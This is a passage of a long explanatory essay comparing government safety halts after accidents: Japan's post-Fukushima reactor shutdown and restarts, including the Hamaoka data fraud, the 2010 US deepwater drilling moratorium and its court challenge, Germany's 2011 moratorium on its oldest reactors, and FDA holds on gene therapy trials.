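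The national government tried to reverse this in June 2011, when the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, declared the inspected reactors safe and asked local leaders to accept their restart. On 4 July the mayor of Genkai, in southern Japan, agreed to let two restart. Two days later the government announced stress tests for all reactors. The mayor felt misled and withdrew his consent. That week the plant's owner, Kyushu Electric, admitted that its staff had arranged for emails supporting the restart to be sent to a televised public meeting as if from ordinary viewers.

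A stress test calculated how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed the plant's design before the fuel was damaged. For the Ohi 3 reactor, on the Sea of Japan coast, the limit was shaking 1.8 times as strong as the design assumed, or a tsunami of 11.4 metres. Reactors that had stopped for inspection had to pass a preliminary test before restarting. Those still running could continue and take a fuller test later.

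Whether a reactor kept running therefore depended largely on when its inspection fell due. Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, had finished its inspection just before the earthquake and was already producing full power in a trial run. The governor let it return to commercial service in August 2011. It was no better protected than the reactors that were idle that month, but keeping it running was politically easier than restarting one of them.

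TEPCO's last working reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, stopped in March 2012. Tomari 3 shut for its next inspection on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970.

Nobody had found a fault shared by all these reactors, whereas the FAA had found one in the MD-11 before grounding it. Governors did not have to justify doing nothing, and no official had to weigh the benefits of a national halt against its drawbacks. The reactors' owners could not appeal, because nobody had made a decision they could challenge.

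### The Ohi restart

Kansai Electric, which serves Osaka and Kyoto, had relied on reactors for more than 40% of its power. In spring 2012 the government forecast that without them the region would fall about 15% short of demand in a hot summer. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda, Kan's successor, proposed restarting Ohi 3 and 4, using the stress tests and provisional safety standards that ministers had drawn up in April.

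The governor of Fukui, the prefecture where the Ohi plant is located, would not take responsibility for the reactors until Prime Minister Noda told the country that it needed them. Noda did so on television on 8 June. The governor consented to the restart on 16 June, and Ohi 3 restarted on 1 July while large crowds protested in Tokyo. Ohi 4 followed later that month.

Peak demand in the region was about a tenth lower than forecast, partly because customers saved electricity. Opponents took this as proof that Kansai could have managed without Ohi, although the margin would have been thin if a large conventional plant had broken down.

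Both reactors shut for inspection in September 2013, and Japan again had no nuclear power. This second period lasted almost two years, until the Sendai 1 reactor in the far south restarted on 11 August 2015. By then, owners had to satisfy a new regulator before restarting any reactor.

### What was wrong with the old regulator

Japan's parliament appointed its own commission to investigate the accident. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a resident of the affected area, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. They concluded in July 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency served the company it was supposed to control. One chapter title in the report's table of contents, reproduced by Mediaterre (2012), describes the regulators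 as "captives" of TEPCO and the electricity companies' federation.

NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and its officials moved between the two. The regulators usually asked the companies what they wanted before introducing a rule. In the early 1990s, for instance, a government safety body decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, the kind of failure that later destroyed Fukushima Daiichi. It then had the companies write the justification.

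The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. That year, NISA asked owners to check old plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO postponed its final report until 2016, and it had not made the reinforcements the first three reactors needed when the earthquake came. NISA could do little except ask again, because it had not set a deadline with a penalty and new standards did not legally bind old plants.

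An independent regulator might not have prevented the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been independent since 1975, and it still let the Davis-Besse plant run for weeks with a badly corroded reactor lid. But a regulator outside the economy ministry would have had less reason to tolerate a ten-year delay.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Parliament replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which began work on 19 September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's approval. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, but the law gives the commissioners independent authority, so ministers cannot order them to approve a reactor.

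The founding law barred the NRA's staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, to stop officials from moving back and forth as they had at NISA. Parliament allowed exceptions during the first five years. Most of the original staff of nearly 500 came from NISA, because few other people in Japan knew how to inspect a reactor, and their habits could take longer to change than their incentives.

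New safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013. They required owners to estimate the largest earthquake and tsunami each site might face and protect the plant against them. No important safety equipment could stand above an active fault. Plants also needed backup power, equipment for dealing with a meltdown, and a separate facility from which staff could control the reactor after a terrorist attack.

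The law also let the NRA apply new rules to old plants, a practice known as backfitting, and stop a plant that did not comply. The NRA used this power in 2020. Several owners had warned that they would finish their anti-terrorism facilities late, and the NRA refused to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric had to shut Sendai 1 that March and Sendai 2 in May, and restarted them towards the end of the year. Unlike NISA's earthquake checks, this rule set a date after which a reactor that did not comply could not run.

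Parliament also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2023 it loosened the limit through an act that took effect in June 2025. The time a reactor spends offline no longer counts towards the total, according to the World Nuclear Association, so a reactor that stood idle for 12 years could run until 72 years after it first started. The act also moved decisions on extensions to the economy ministry, while the NRA still checks old reactors for ageing.

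One of the five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change in February 2023 because he did not think it made plants safer or reflected any new scientific finding. Some of a reactor's parts age and engineering knowledge advances even while it is shut down, though supporters could reply that a reactor wears more slowly when it isn't producing power. By November 2025, six of the restarted reactors were more than 40 years old, and two of those were more than 50, according to JAIF, the industry's association.

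### Review, consent and the courts

The NRA reviews a reactor in stages. It approves the basic design changes, then the detailed construction plans and the operating rules, and finally inspects the finished work. Sendai's owner applied on the day the new standards took effect and needed 25 months to restart its first reactor, and most reactors have taken far longer.

A review can also end in a refusal. In 2024 the NRA concluded that Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan, did not meet its standards because of an active fault under the plant, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. A seawall would not address the fault, so the owner has no obvious way to comply.

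The first 12 reactors to restart were all pressurised-water reactors. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi were boiling-water reactors, and none of that type restarted until Onagawa 2 in October 2024. Boiling-water reactors usually have smaller containment buildings, in which pressure rises faster during a meltdown, so the NRA required filtered vents on them from the start and gave owners of pressurised-water reactors more time. The NRA thus treated the two designs differently, whereas the shutdown of 2011 and 2012 had applied to both alike.

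Restarting a reactor still also depends on local consent, which has no basis in national law. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, repeatedly said that the agency checked whether a reactor met the standards and did not declare it safe. Ministers said they would restart whatever the NRA had approved. That left governors to reassure residents about a decision for which neither the NRA nor the ministers took full responsibility.

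Local leaders can also bargain over their consent. In 2025 the national government offered to pay for all the evacuation roads around Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and TEPCO promised ¥100 billion to Niigata, the surrounding prefecture. The governor agreed to the restart that November. Residents near a reactor have a fair claim to compensation for the risk, but roads and money don't make the reactor less likely to fail.

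Residents can also ask a court for an injunction, which may take effect at once. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric not to operate Takahama 3 and 4, although the NRA had approved both and Takahama 3 was running. The residents who sued lived in a neighboring prefecture, whose governor had no veto. A higher court lifted the injunction a year later.

The Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor in December 2017 because of the risk from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 km away, and lifted its order the following September. In 2021 a court in Mito barred the operation of Tokai 2, north-east of Tokyo, because local authorities had not prepared adequate evacuation plans. More than 900,000 people live within 30 km of the plant.

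The Mito judges had found a real gap, since the NRA does not review evacuation plans when it decides whether a reactor may run. The volcano ruling is harder to defend. An eruption large enough to reach the reactor would already put people nearby in mortal danger, and judges have no better means than the NRA's specialists of estimating how often such eruptions happen. The injunctions mean that owners may have to stop a reactor even if it has every approval.

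### Fifteen restarts

By August 2025, 14 reactors had restarted, according to *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, a page from Japan's economy ministry (METI). Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 became the fifteenth in 2026. The World Nuclear Association reported that another 18 operable reactors had not restarted, and that their owners had applied by July to restart ten of them. Owners have permanently closed the remaining 21 of the original 54, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. Some owners of older reactors decided, as UPS did with its MD-11s, that the required work would cost more than the plant was worth.

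Kashiwazaki-Kariwa faced long delays even after passing its review. TEPCO applied in September 2013 and the NRA cleared reactors 6 and 7 in 2017, but security breaches and unfinished safety work then delayed them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO started reactor 6 in January 2026, for the first time in 13 years and 10 months, but soon had to stop and tried again on 9 February. American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026) reported that a small electrical leak from the generator then delayed commercial operation from March to April.

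Reactor 7 has had its fuel loaded since 2024. TEPCO had planned to restart it by 2030 but announced in November 2026 a further delay of more than a year because the anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Tomari, the last plant to stop, should restart in 2027 after 15 years offline, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

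Restarted reactors may run out of room for used fuel. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the storage pool at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 is 88% full, and that the plant is one of three whose pools will fill within five years. Japan already lacked a permanent place for this waste before the accident, but reactors produced no more of it while they were shut down.

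The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20% of electricity by the 2040 financial year, up from 9% in 2024. That would take up to 30 reactors, twice the present number, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026).

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Hamaoka's reactors have not run since Kan's request. Chubu applied to restart reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015. In January 2026, while the NRA was still reviewing both applications, the company admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data to its own advantage.

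An owner must calculate the strongest shaking that its plant has to withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Suppose all the simulations averaged 1,000 units of shaking and the preferred wave reached only 800. If employees chose 19 others that also averaged about 800, the preferred wave would look typical, and the plant would need less strengthening.

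A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208. The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. The practice had begun by 2012, before the new standards existed. World Nuclear News reported that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, and that management dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021. The NRA said in July 2026 that Chubu had also tried to hide data after the investigation began.

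On 14 September Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that its president and chairman would resign. The company submitted an improvement plan in November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that NRA officials had given the case the most serious of four ratings and would probably penalise Chubu before the end of the year (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026).

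The scandal shows a weakness in making restart depend on a technical review. The regulator needs calculations that only the owner can supply, and the owner loses money every month it goes without approval. The FAA depended on Boeing in the same way in 2019, but Boeing supplied its evidence promptly, whereas Chubu's staff deceived the NRA for over a decade. The NRA's strictness may have increased the temptation to deceive it, though a laxer regulator would have let the reactors run on the basis of the same false numbers.

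In 2011, Kan overruled Chubu's assurances about earthquakes without much technical evidence of his own. The company's later fraud does not prove that those assurances were false, but it makes his refusal to rely on them look wiser.

### The cost of replacing the reactors

Japan replaced the lost power mainly with imported gas, oil and coal, and consumers used less electricity. EIA estimates that one reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, should produce about 9,500 gigawatt-hours a year and save about 1.3 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas. Japan's whole fleet generated roughly 30 times as much in 2010, so replacing it entirely with gas would have taken about 40 million tonnes a year. Gas imports rose by only about 17 million tonnes between 2010 and 2012 because other fuels and lower demand made up the rest.

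The economy ministry estimated the extra fuel bill at ¥3.6 trillion for the year to March 2014. Japan's greenhouse-gas emissions reached a record of about 1.4 billion tonnes that year. By the following year, households were paying about 25% more for electricity than in 2010, and industry 38% more. The shutdown did not cause all of the increase in electricity prices, because the yen had weakened, oil was expensive until late 2014, and customers had begun paying a surcharge for renewable energy.

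The fuel bill can be roughly compared with the expected cost of accidents. Japan's reactors had accumulated about 1,500 years of operation by 2011, with one major accident. At that rate, 50 reactors would have one major accident every 30 years. In 2016 the government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, or about ¥0.7 trillion a year over 30 years. So at 2013 fuel prices, closing every reactor made financial sense only if the risk was about five times what the historical record implied.

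One accident provides very little data, and the next could have been much worse. In March 2011, an official worst-case scenario for Fukushima involved evacuating areas up to 250 km away, including Tokyo. The calculation is still a reason to close only plants with an unusually high known risk, such as Hamaoka, rather than all of them. Owners could also have restarted some reactors sooner if the government had set restart standards in 2011 instead of 2013.

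### Deaths from dearer electricity

The best-known estimate of the shutdown's harm to people comes from Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. They studied whether people died because electricity became too expensive to heat their homes properly. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, partly because some utilities had relied more on reactors. The economists used those differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and whether deaths in a given kind of weather increased more where prices had risen more.

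They found additional deaths mainly in very cold weather. A 2019 version of the paper put the total at at least 1,280 between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which held 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600. They compared the 1,280 with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

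That comparison is less certain than it sounds. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to hardship after the disaster, which exceeds the count for the 21 cities but not the national extrapolation. Several reactors would have stayed shut after the earthquake whatever the government did, so the policy did not cause every death from higher prices. The study doesn't account for any accident the shutdown may have prevented, but it also leaves out deaths from the air pollution caused by burning extra coal and oil.

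The most serious challenge to Neidell and colleagues' findings comes from *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023), which compared regions with different official targets for saving electricity over the same period. The study also found increased mortality, but particularly on extremely hot days, as people followed government advice to use less air conditioning. Motives other than price explained most of the reduction in electricity use. If that is right, Neidell and colleagues may have attributed some of the campaigns' effects to prices and missed many summer deaths.

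He and Tanaka's estimate is far larger, at about 7,710 additional deaths a year, most of them among people over 65, according to Context. Heatstroke was listed on death certificates as the cause of only about a thousand deaths or fewer in each of those years. Heat also kills through heart and lung disease, and those deaths are rarely attributed to the weather on certificates, but the gap is still wide enough to treat the estimate with caution. The two totals can't be added together, because both studies measure the effects of people using less electricity.

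When Kan asked Chubu to close Hamaoka, he said the country could get through the summer if everyone saved power. Many of the deaths that He and Tanaka describe resulted from these power savings. Clear advice that elderly people should keep their air conditioning on, with larger cuts for offices and factories, might have prevented some of these deaths while the reactors stayed shut.

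## Two halts that courts rejected: US deepwater drilling and Germany's oldest reactors

Japan's reactor owners had no national order to challenge in court. In the United States in 2010 and Germany in 2011, governments did order an industry to halt after an accident. Companies sued and won, but the rigs mostly stayed idle and the reactors never ran again.

### Thirty-three rigs in the Gulf of Mexico

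On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP off Louisiana, exploded and killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well until mid-July. President Obama gave the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, 30 days to review safety. On 28 May, the day after the department finished its report, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. Work had to stop on 33 wells, though existing wells could keep producing oil and BP could go on drilling relief wells to stop the leak.

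Interior had some reason to suspect a shared fault. A floating rig relies on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves that should seal the well if oil and gas surge up it. The preventer usually sits on the sea floor, where crews can't easily inspect or repair it. As a last resort, blades called shear rams cut through the pipe and close the well. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer failed to seal the well, and Interior had on file a study in which the rams on three of six tested rigs had failed to cut their pipe samples. In a follow-up study with 214 pieces of pipe, 7.5% of attempts to cut the pipe failed.

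Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman barred the government from enforcing the moratorium.

### What the judge objected to

The law let Interior suspend drilling that threatened "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm". Feldman reviewed whether Interior's decision was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and did not rule on whether deepwater drilling was that dangerous. To pass that test, an agency must have considered the relevant factors, including obvious alternatives, and explained how the facts led to its choice. The ruling was also preliminary, so the companies had to show only that they would probably win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

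*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010) found almost nothing in the Interior Department's report to connect its findings with a halt of this size. The report analysed the Deepwater Horizon and BP, but not the danger from the 33 other wells. Most of the rigs had passed a government inspection since the explosion. Interior had apparently not considered suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules, although its own regulations seemed to provide for decisions about individual sites.

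Feldman also could not work out what counted as deep water. The report discussed the difficulties of drilling below 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500 feet, but Interior's notice to companies set the limit at 500. Government lawyers pointed out that rigs have to float in water deeper than that. This was a sensible reason for the limit, but Interior had not stated it when issuing the order, and a court reviews the reasons an agency gave at the time.

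Feldman's argument was weaker when he asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Aviation authorities ground aircraft of the same type on roughly that reasoning. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group, used the comparison to support the government, saying it would be reasonable to ground a fleet after a 747 crashed. The 33 rigs were not all one model, and at least 19 companies besides BP operated deepwater rigs. But the rigs relied on the same kind of device to stop a blowout, and the devices on half the rigs in one test had failed to cut the pipe. Feldman reasonably found it "incomprehensible" that those results supported a limit of 500 feet, but they were still evidence about the equipment, and Interior could have built its case on them.

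Feldman also gave too little weight to doubts about the inspectors. Environmental groups supporting the moratorium argued that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), Interior's drilling regulator, was incompetent and corrupt. Feldman could not see how this helped the government, though he conceded that passing an inspection might mean little if the inspectors or their rules were inadequate. That possibility was a good reason to stop every rig until someone more reliable had checked it.

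Interior's one argument that didn't depend on any fault in the other rigs was that the BP spill was using so much of the government's response capacity that the government might not have coped with a second spill. Feldman called this "a disturbing admission", but it justified a blanket halt better than anything in the report, because the same shortage would have hampered the response to a blowout on even the best-run rig.

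### The edited report

The report's executive summary said that seven experts chosen through the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. The experts had agreed with the safety measures, but the draft they saw proposed halting only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. Five of them, with three other experts whom Interior had consulted, publicly rejected the blanket moratorium. Their statement, *Our Views Are Not Appropriately Represented*, said Salazar's report misrepresented their position. They thought a blanket halt would not measurably reduce risk and might do more lasting economic damage than the spill.

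Interior's inspector general later found that White House staff's edits to the draft summary had falsely implied that the experts had reviewed the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading* (2010). The inspector general also found that Interior had not intended to imply this, and Salazar apologised to the experts.

The false claim made the order harder to defend. Judges usually defer to an agency on technical questions because it has expertise they lack, but here the agency's experts had disowned its main recommendation. Feldman wrote that the episode might cause "some apprehension about the probity of the process".

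### The second suspension

Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order, so companies had little reason to start drilling again. An appeals court refused to reinstate the May moratorium while the government appealed. On 12 July Salazar replaced it with a second suspension, to last until 30 November.

The new order had no depth limit and applied instead to rigs with a blowout preventer on the sea floor and floating rigs with one at the surface. In practice it stopped much the same rigs as before, but Salazar now explained why. He argued that companies had not yet shown they could drill safely, that nobody had a proven way to contain a deepwater blowout, and that BP's well was tying up the ships and equipment needed to clean up another spill.

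The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then declined to rule on whether Feldman's injunction had been right, because the order it blocked no longer existed. In February 2011, Feldman held Interior in contempt for effectively reimposing the moratorium and ordered it to pay the companies' legal costs. The appeals court overturned this in 2012 by two votes to one, because the injunction had only barred Interior from enforcing the May order. An agency whose halt is blocked for inadequate reasons can therefore issue a similar halt with better ones.

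Salazar lifted the second suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early, after Interior wrote stricter rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management. A company's chief executive now had to certify that a rig complied. Companies also had to show they could contain a blowout on the sea floor, which required equipment the industry was still building. Interior did not approve the first new well of the kind it had suspended until 28 February 2011.

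Companies complained that the moratorium had in effect continued. In February Feldman ordered Interior to decide on several delayed applications within 30 days. The new requirements caused some of the delay, though, and drilling without containment equipment would have repeated the mistake that let BP's well leak for 87 days. A halt to production or drilling can easily outlast the formal order when the regulator must approve each restart separately.

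### Forecast and measured job losses

Feldman cited an estimate that 150,000 jobs depended directly on offshore operations, but that figure covered the whole industry, most of which could keep working. In July 2010 Interior officials privately estimated that the suspension would lead to about 23,000 job losses, and a government report in September put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000.

Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, later compared employment in the coastal counties of the Gulf states with that elsewhere in the region. Employment and wages in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes rose relative to the comparison areas. Drilling companies had kept many workers on for maintenance, and only a few rigs left for other countries. BP was also hiring people to clean up and paying compensation, so Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, BP's spending and the moratorium. Some businesses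 that served the rigs surely lost work that doesn't show up in these totals, but a loss of 23,000 jobs probably would have.

A rough cost comparison suggests the halt was defensible but not obviously right. Joseph Mason, an economist working for an industry group, estimated that six months without deepwater drilling would cost the Gulf region $2.1 billion in output. BP eventually paid about $65 billion for its spill. On those figures, the halt was worthwhile if it cut the chance of another such spill by more than about 3 percentage points (2.1 ÷ 65). No earlier well in US waters had spilled anywhere near as much oil, so a 3% risk over six months looks high. The case for the halt is stronger if a second spill would have been worse because the response fleet was busy, but it weakens as the fleet becomes free. By that reasoning, it made sense to halt drilling in May and to lift the halt well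 before the six months were up.

Interior also broke up MMS, which had sold drilling leases, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules. Salazar announced the split in May 2010, and by October 2011 three separate bodies had taken over these jobs. Like Japan's old nuclear regulator, MMS had been expected to both regulate its industry and promote it.

### Germany's seven oldest reactors

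The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan prompted Germany's halt. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck the plant, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a recent law that had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors. Officials then realised that suspending the extension would close only one of them, Neckarwestheim 1, because the others could still produce electricity under the older law.

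The environment ministry had meanwhile found another way in Section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets authorities stop a plant whose condition could endanger life, health or property through radiation. On Tuesday Merkel met the premiers of the states with nuclear plants, and they agreed to close the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed all 17. The states, which enforce nuclear law on the federal government's behalf, issued the orders.

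The fullest account of that week comes from *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), the report of an inquiry by the parliament of Hesse, the state where the Biblis A and B reactors stood. Witnesses told the inquiry that they had barely considered a new law because passing one would take weeks or months. Gerald Hennenhöfer, the federal official who proposed using section 19(3), said nobody yet knew what had gone wrong in Japan. An earthquake had started the accident, so the methods for designing reactors to withstand earthquakes might be wrong in Germany too. He thought it reasonable to stop the plants with 1970s designs until the review was complete. European regulators reasoned similarly eight years later, when they grounded the 737 MAX before anyone could explain its crashes.

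Hesse's nuclear supervisors did not think the news from Japan required shutting Biblis. Officials from Hesse and Lower Saxony raised legal objections at a meeting on the Tuesday, until Lower Saxony's minister told his official to stop. The federal ministry then had two draft justifications for the orders and sent the states the shorter one, which the inquiry considered legally flawed. Bavarian officials wrote in a note that the ministry wanted them to copy its text word for word.

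The inquiry put most of the blame on the federal government. Its majority came from the parties governing Hesse, one of which had also been in power there in 2011, so they had an interest in that conclusion. The opposition parties wrote dissenting reports. But the documents support the majority's main point that the federal government announced the halt before consulting the states.

State elections were also approaching. Baden-Württemberg, which had two of the seven reactors, voted on 27 March, nine days after Hesse issued its orders. According to leaked minutes, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders that the elections explained the moratorium and that decisions under such pressure were not always rational. Brüderle disputed the minutes. Merkel's party, which had governed the state for 58 years, lost power to a coalition led by the Greens.

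### The Biblis rulings

RWE, which owned Biblis, shut reactor A immediately, as World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reported. Reactor B was already out of service for maintenance. RWE sued on 1 April. The orders expired in June, before the court ruled, so the company asked instead for a declaration that they had been unlawful, which would help it claim damages.

The administrative court of Hesse gave that declaration in February 2013 on two grounds, either of which was sufficient. The state had not given RWE a proper hearing before closing the reactors. The orders were also wrong in substance, because the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not properly exercised its discretion, and a three-month closure was disproportionate.

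In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal. It held that the lack of a hearing was enough to support the judgment and did not examine the other ground. The highest court to consider the case therefore never decided whether section 19(3) could justify a moratorium of this kind.

In a legal analysis, *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung*, Schulze (2011) accepted that a suspected danger can satisfy section 19(3), but argued that the suspicion must concern the particular plant. Nothing about the seven German reactors had changed on 11 March, but the government had changed its view of how much risk was acceptable. Schulze argued that only lawmakers could change that threshold. He was writing for the Öko-Institut, a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, so he had no obvious reason to favour the reactors' owners.

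Schulze also criticised the choice of reactors by age. The government would have had to show that older plants were exposed to the risk revealed in Japan and that newer ones were protected from it, for instance by better backup power. He went too far in also objecting that a shutdown could not remove the danger because a stopped reactor still needs cooling. Fuel gives off about 6% of a reactor's full-power heat just after shutdown but less than 1% a day later, so operators of a reactor that has been off for weeks have much longer to restore cooling if it fails.

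### The phase-out law and compensation

The federal environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, said on 14 March that he did not expect the closed reactors to restart, although the review had not begun. In May the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against flooding and loss of power. The government decided to close them anyway. A new law, in force from 6 August 2011, ended the operating rights of the seven reactors and of an eighth, Krümmel, which had been mostly out of service since 2007. It gave closing dates for the other nine, the last of which shut in April 2023.

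Because of the law, the government did not have to justify further orders. Parliament could decide that Germany no longer accepted the risk of nuclear power without showing that any particular plant was dangerous. By the time RWE won in court, its reactors had already lost the right to operate.

RWE claimed about €235 million from Hesse and the federal government for the three-month closure, but later dropped the case as part of a wider settlement over the cost of nuclear waste. Two other companies, EnBW and E.ON, lost similar claims in 2016 because they had not challenged the orders in 2011. In Germany a lawsuit normally suspends an administrative order unless the authority orders immediate enforcement, so the judges thought the companies could have avoided much of their loss by suing. An operator that doesn't sue because it wants to keep the government's goodwill may therefore lose its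 right to compensation.

The companies did better against the phase-out law. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it but required compensation for some electricity the companies had been entitled to produce and for investments they made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

### Deaths from coal smoke

The costs to the public may have been much larger. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated that closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017 cost Germany about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this was the value placed on 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the closures had killed thousands of people.

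The economists estimated these deaths rather than counting them in medical records. They trained a computer model on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists then estimated how the extra smoke affected people living near the plants. They found that even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far below $12 billion a year.

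Several assumptions affect the total. Hourly output for individual plants was available only from 2015, so the results for earlier years depend more on the model. The figures imply a value of about $7.6 million per death (70% of $12 billion, divided by 1,100). Air pollution mainly kills older people, so valuing the years of life lost instead would usually give a lower cost for the same number of deaths. In the revised version published in a journal, the economists put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

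Defenders of the phase-out can also object that the model takes as given the growth in Germany's renewable capacity, which more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. If the loss of nuclear power led Germany to build wind and solar plants faster, some of the coal that the study attributes to the phase-out would have been burned anyway. However, Germany could have built the same wind farms and closed coal plants instead of reactors, and that is the relevant comparison for health.

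Most of these costs came from the permanent phase-out. Three months at the 2020 study's annual rate would mean about 275 deaths and $3 billion. The moratorium's share was smaller because Biblis B would have been out of service until late May anyway, and another of the seven reactors, Brunsbüttel, had not run since 2007.

Even so, the moratorium looks expensive for the risk it removed. Japan's record up to 2011 was one major accident in about 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, seven reactors running for three months, or 1.75 reactor-years, had about a 1 in 860 chance of an accident. If an accident cost $200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, the expected saving was about $230 million. To justify the cost of the moratorium, the risk would have had to be several times higher than Japan's record suggests, and the German plants faced no tsunami risk. Merkel's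 government had none of these figures on 14 March, when the reactors in Japan were still exploding, and a pause of a few weeks to find out why was reasonable. By May its own experts had given it grounds to let some of the plants restart.

### What the orders lacked in law

Salazar needed less than three weeks to replace the reasoning that Feldman had rejected. Better reasoning alone would not have made the German orders lawful, because they rested on a general doubt about nuclear power and not on a specific danger at Biblis. Hesse needed evidence about its own reactors, or the federal government needed a new law. The Bundestag passed the phase-out law 24 days after the cabinet approved it, so it could probably have passed a short law suspending the oldest reactors' licences within a month. The owners might have agreed to shut the reactors down voluntarily until then, since RWE had said from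 the start that it would accept the government's decision.

The missing hearing was the easiest fault to avoid. One group of federal officials had planned to hear the companies by Friday 18 March, the day Hesse issued its orders. German law lets an authority skip a hearing if delay would be dangerous, and usually lets it hold a missed hearing afterwards, but Hesse did neither properly. American nuclear regulators have clearer authority to close a plant first and hear its owner later.

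Both governments were also using powers designed for individual sites. Interior's rules referred to suspending operations on a lease or part of one, and section 19(3) referred to the condition of a plant, whereas an airworthiness directive covers a whole aircraft design. Salazar and the German states had to connect one accident to many other sites themselves, and the rigs and reactors differed from one another far more than aircraft of one type do.

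## FDA clinical holds on gene therapy trials

The FDA's power to stop drug trials also applies to one applicant at a time, but in January 2003 the agency used it to halt 27 gene therapy trials across the United States after two children in a French trial developed leukaemia. The halt had a firmer basis than the American drilling moratorium or the German reactor orders, because the trials shared a method that scientists could link directly to the disease.

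### How a clinical hold works

Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people must file an application with the FDA. The FDA can stop a trial by issuing a clinical hold, which covers one or more studies under a single application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can stop an early trial if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks, or if the brochure describing the drug to investigators is misleading. It can also stop a later trial if the design clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives. One of the FDA's examples of grounds for a hold is a plan to dose every subject at once with a drug that might cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

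The FDA's power to halt a trial because its application lacks information is especially useful for a class-wide hold. When a patient in one trial falls ill, the applications for similar trials become out of date, and the FDA can stop those trials without first proving that they are dangerous.

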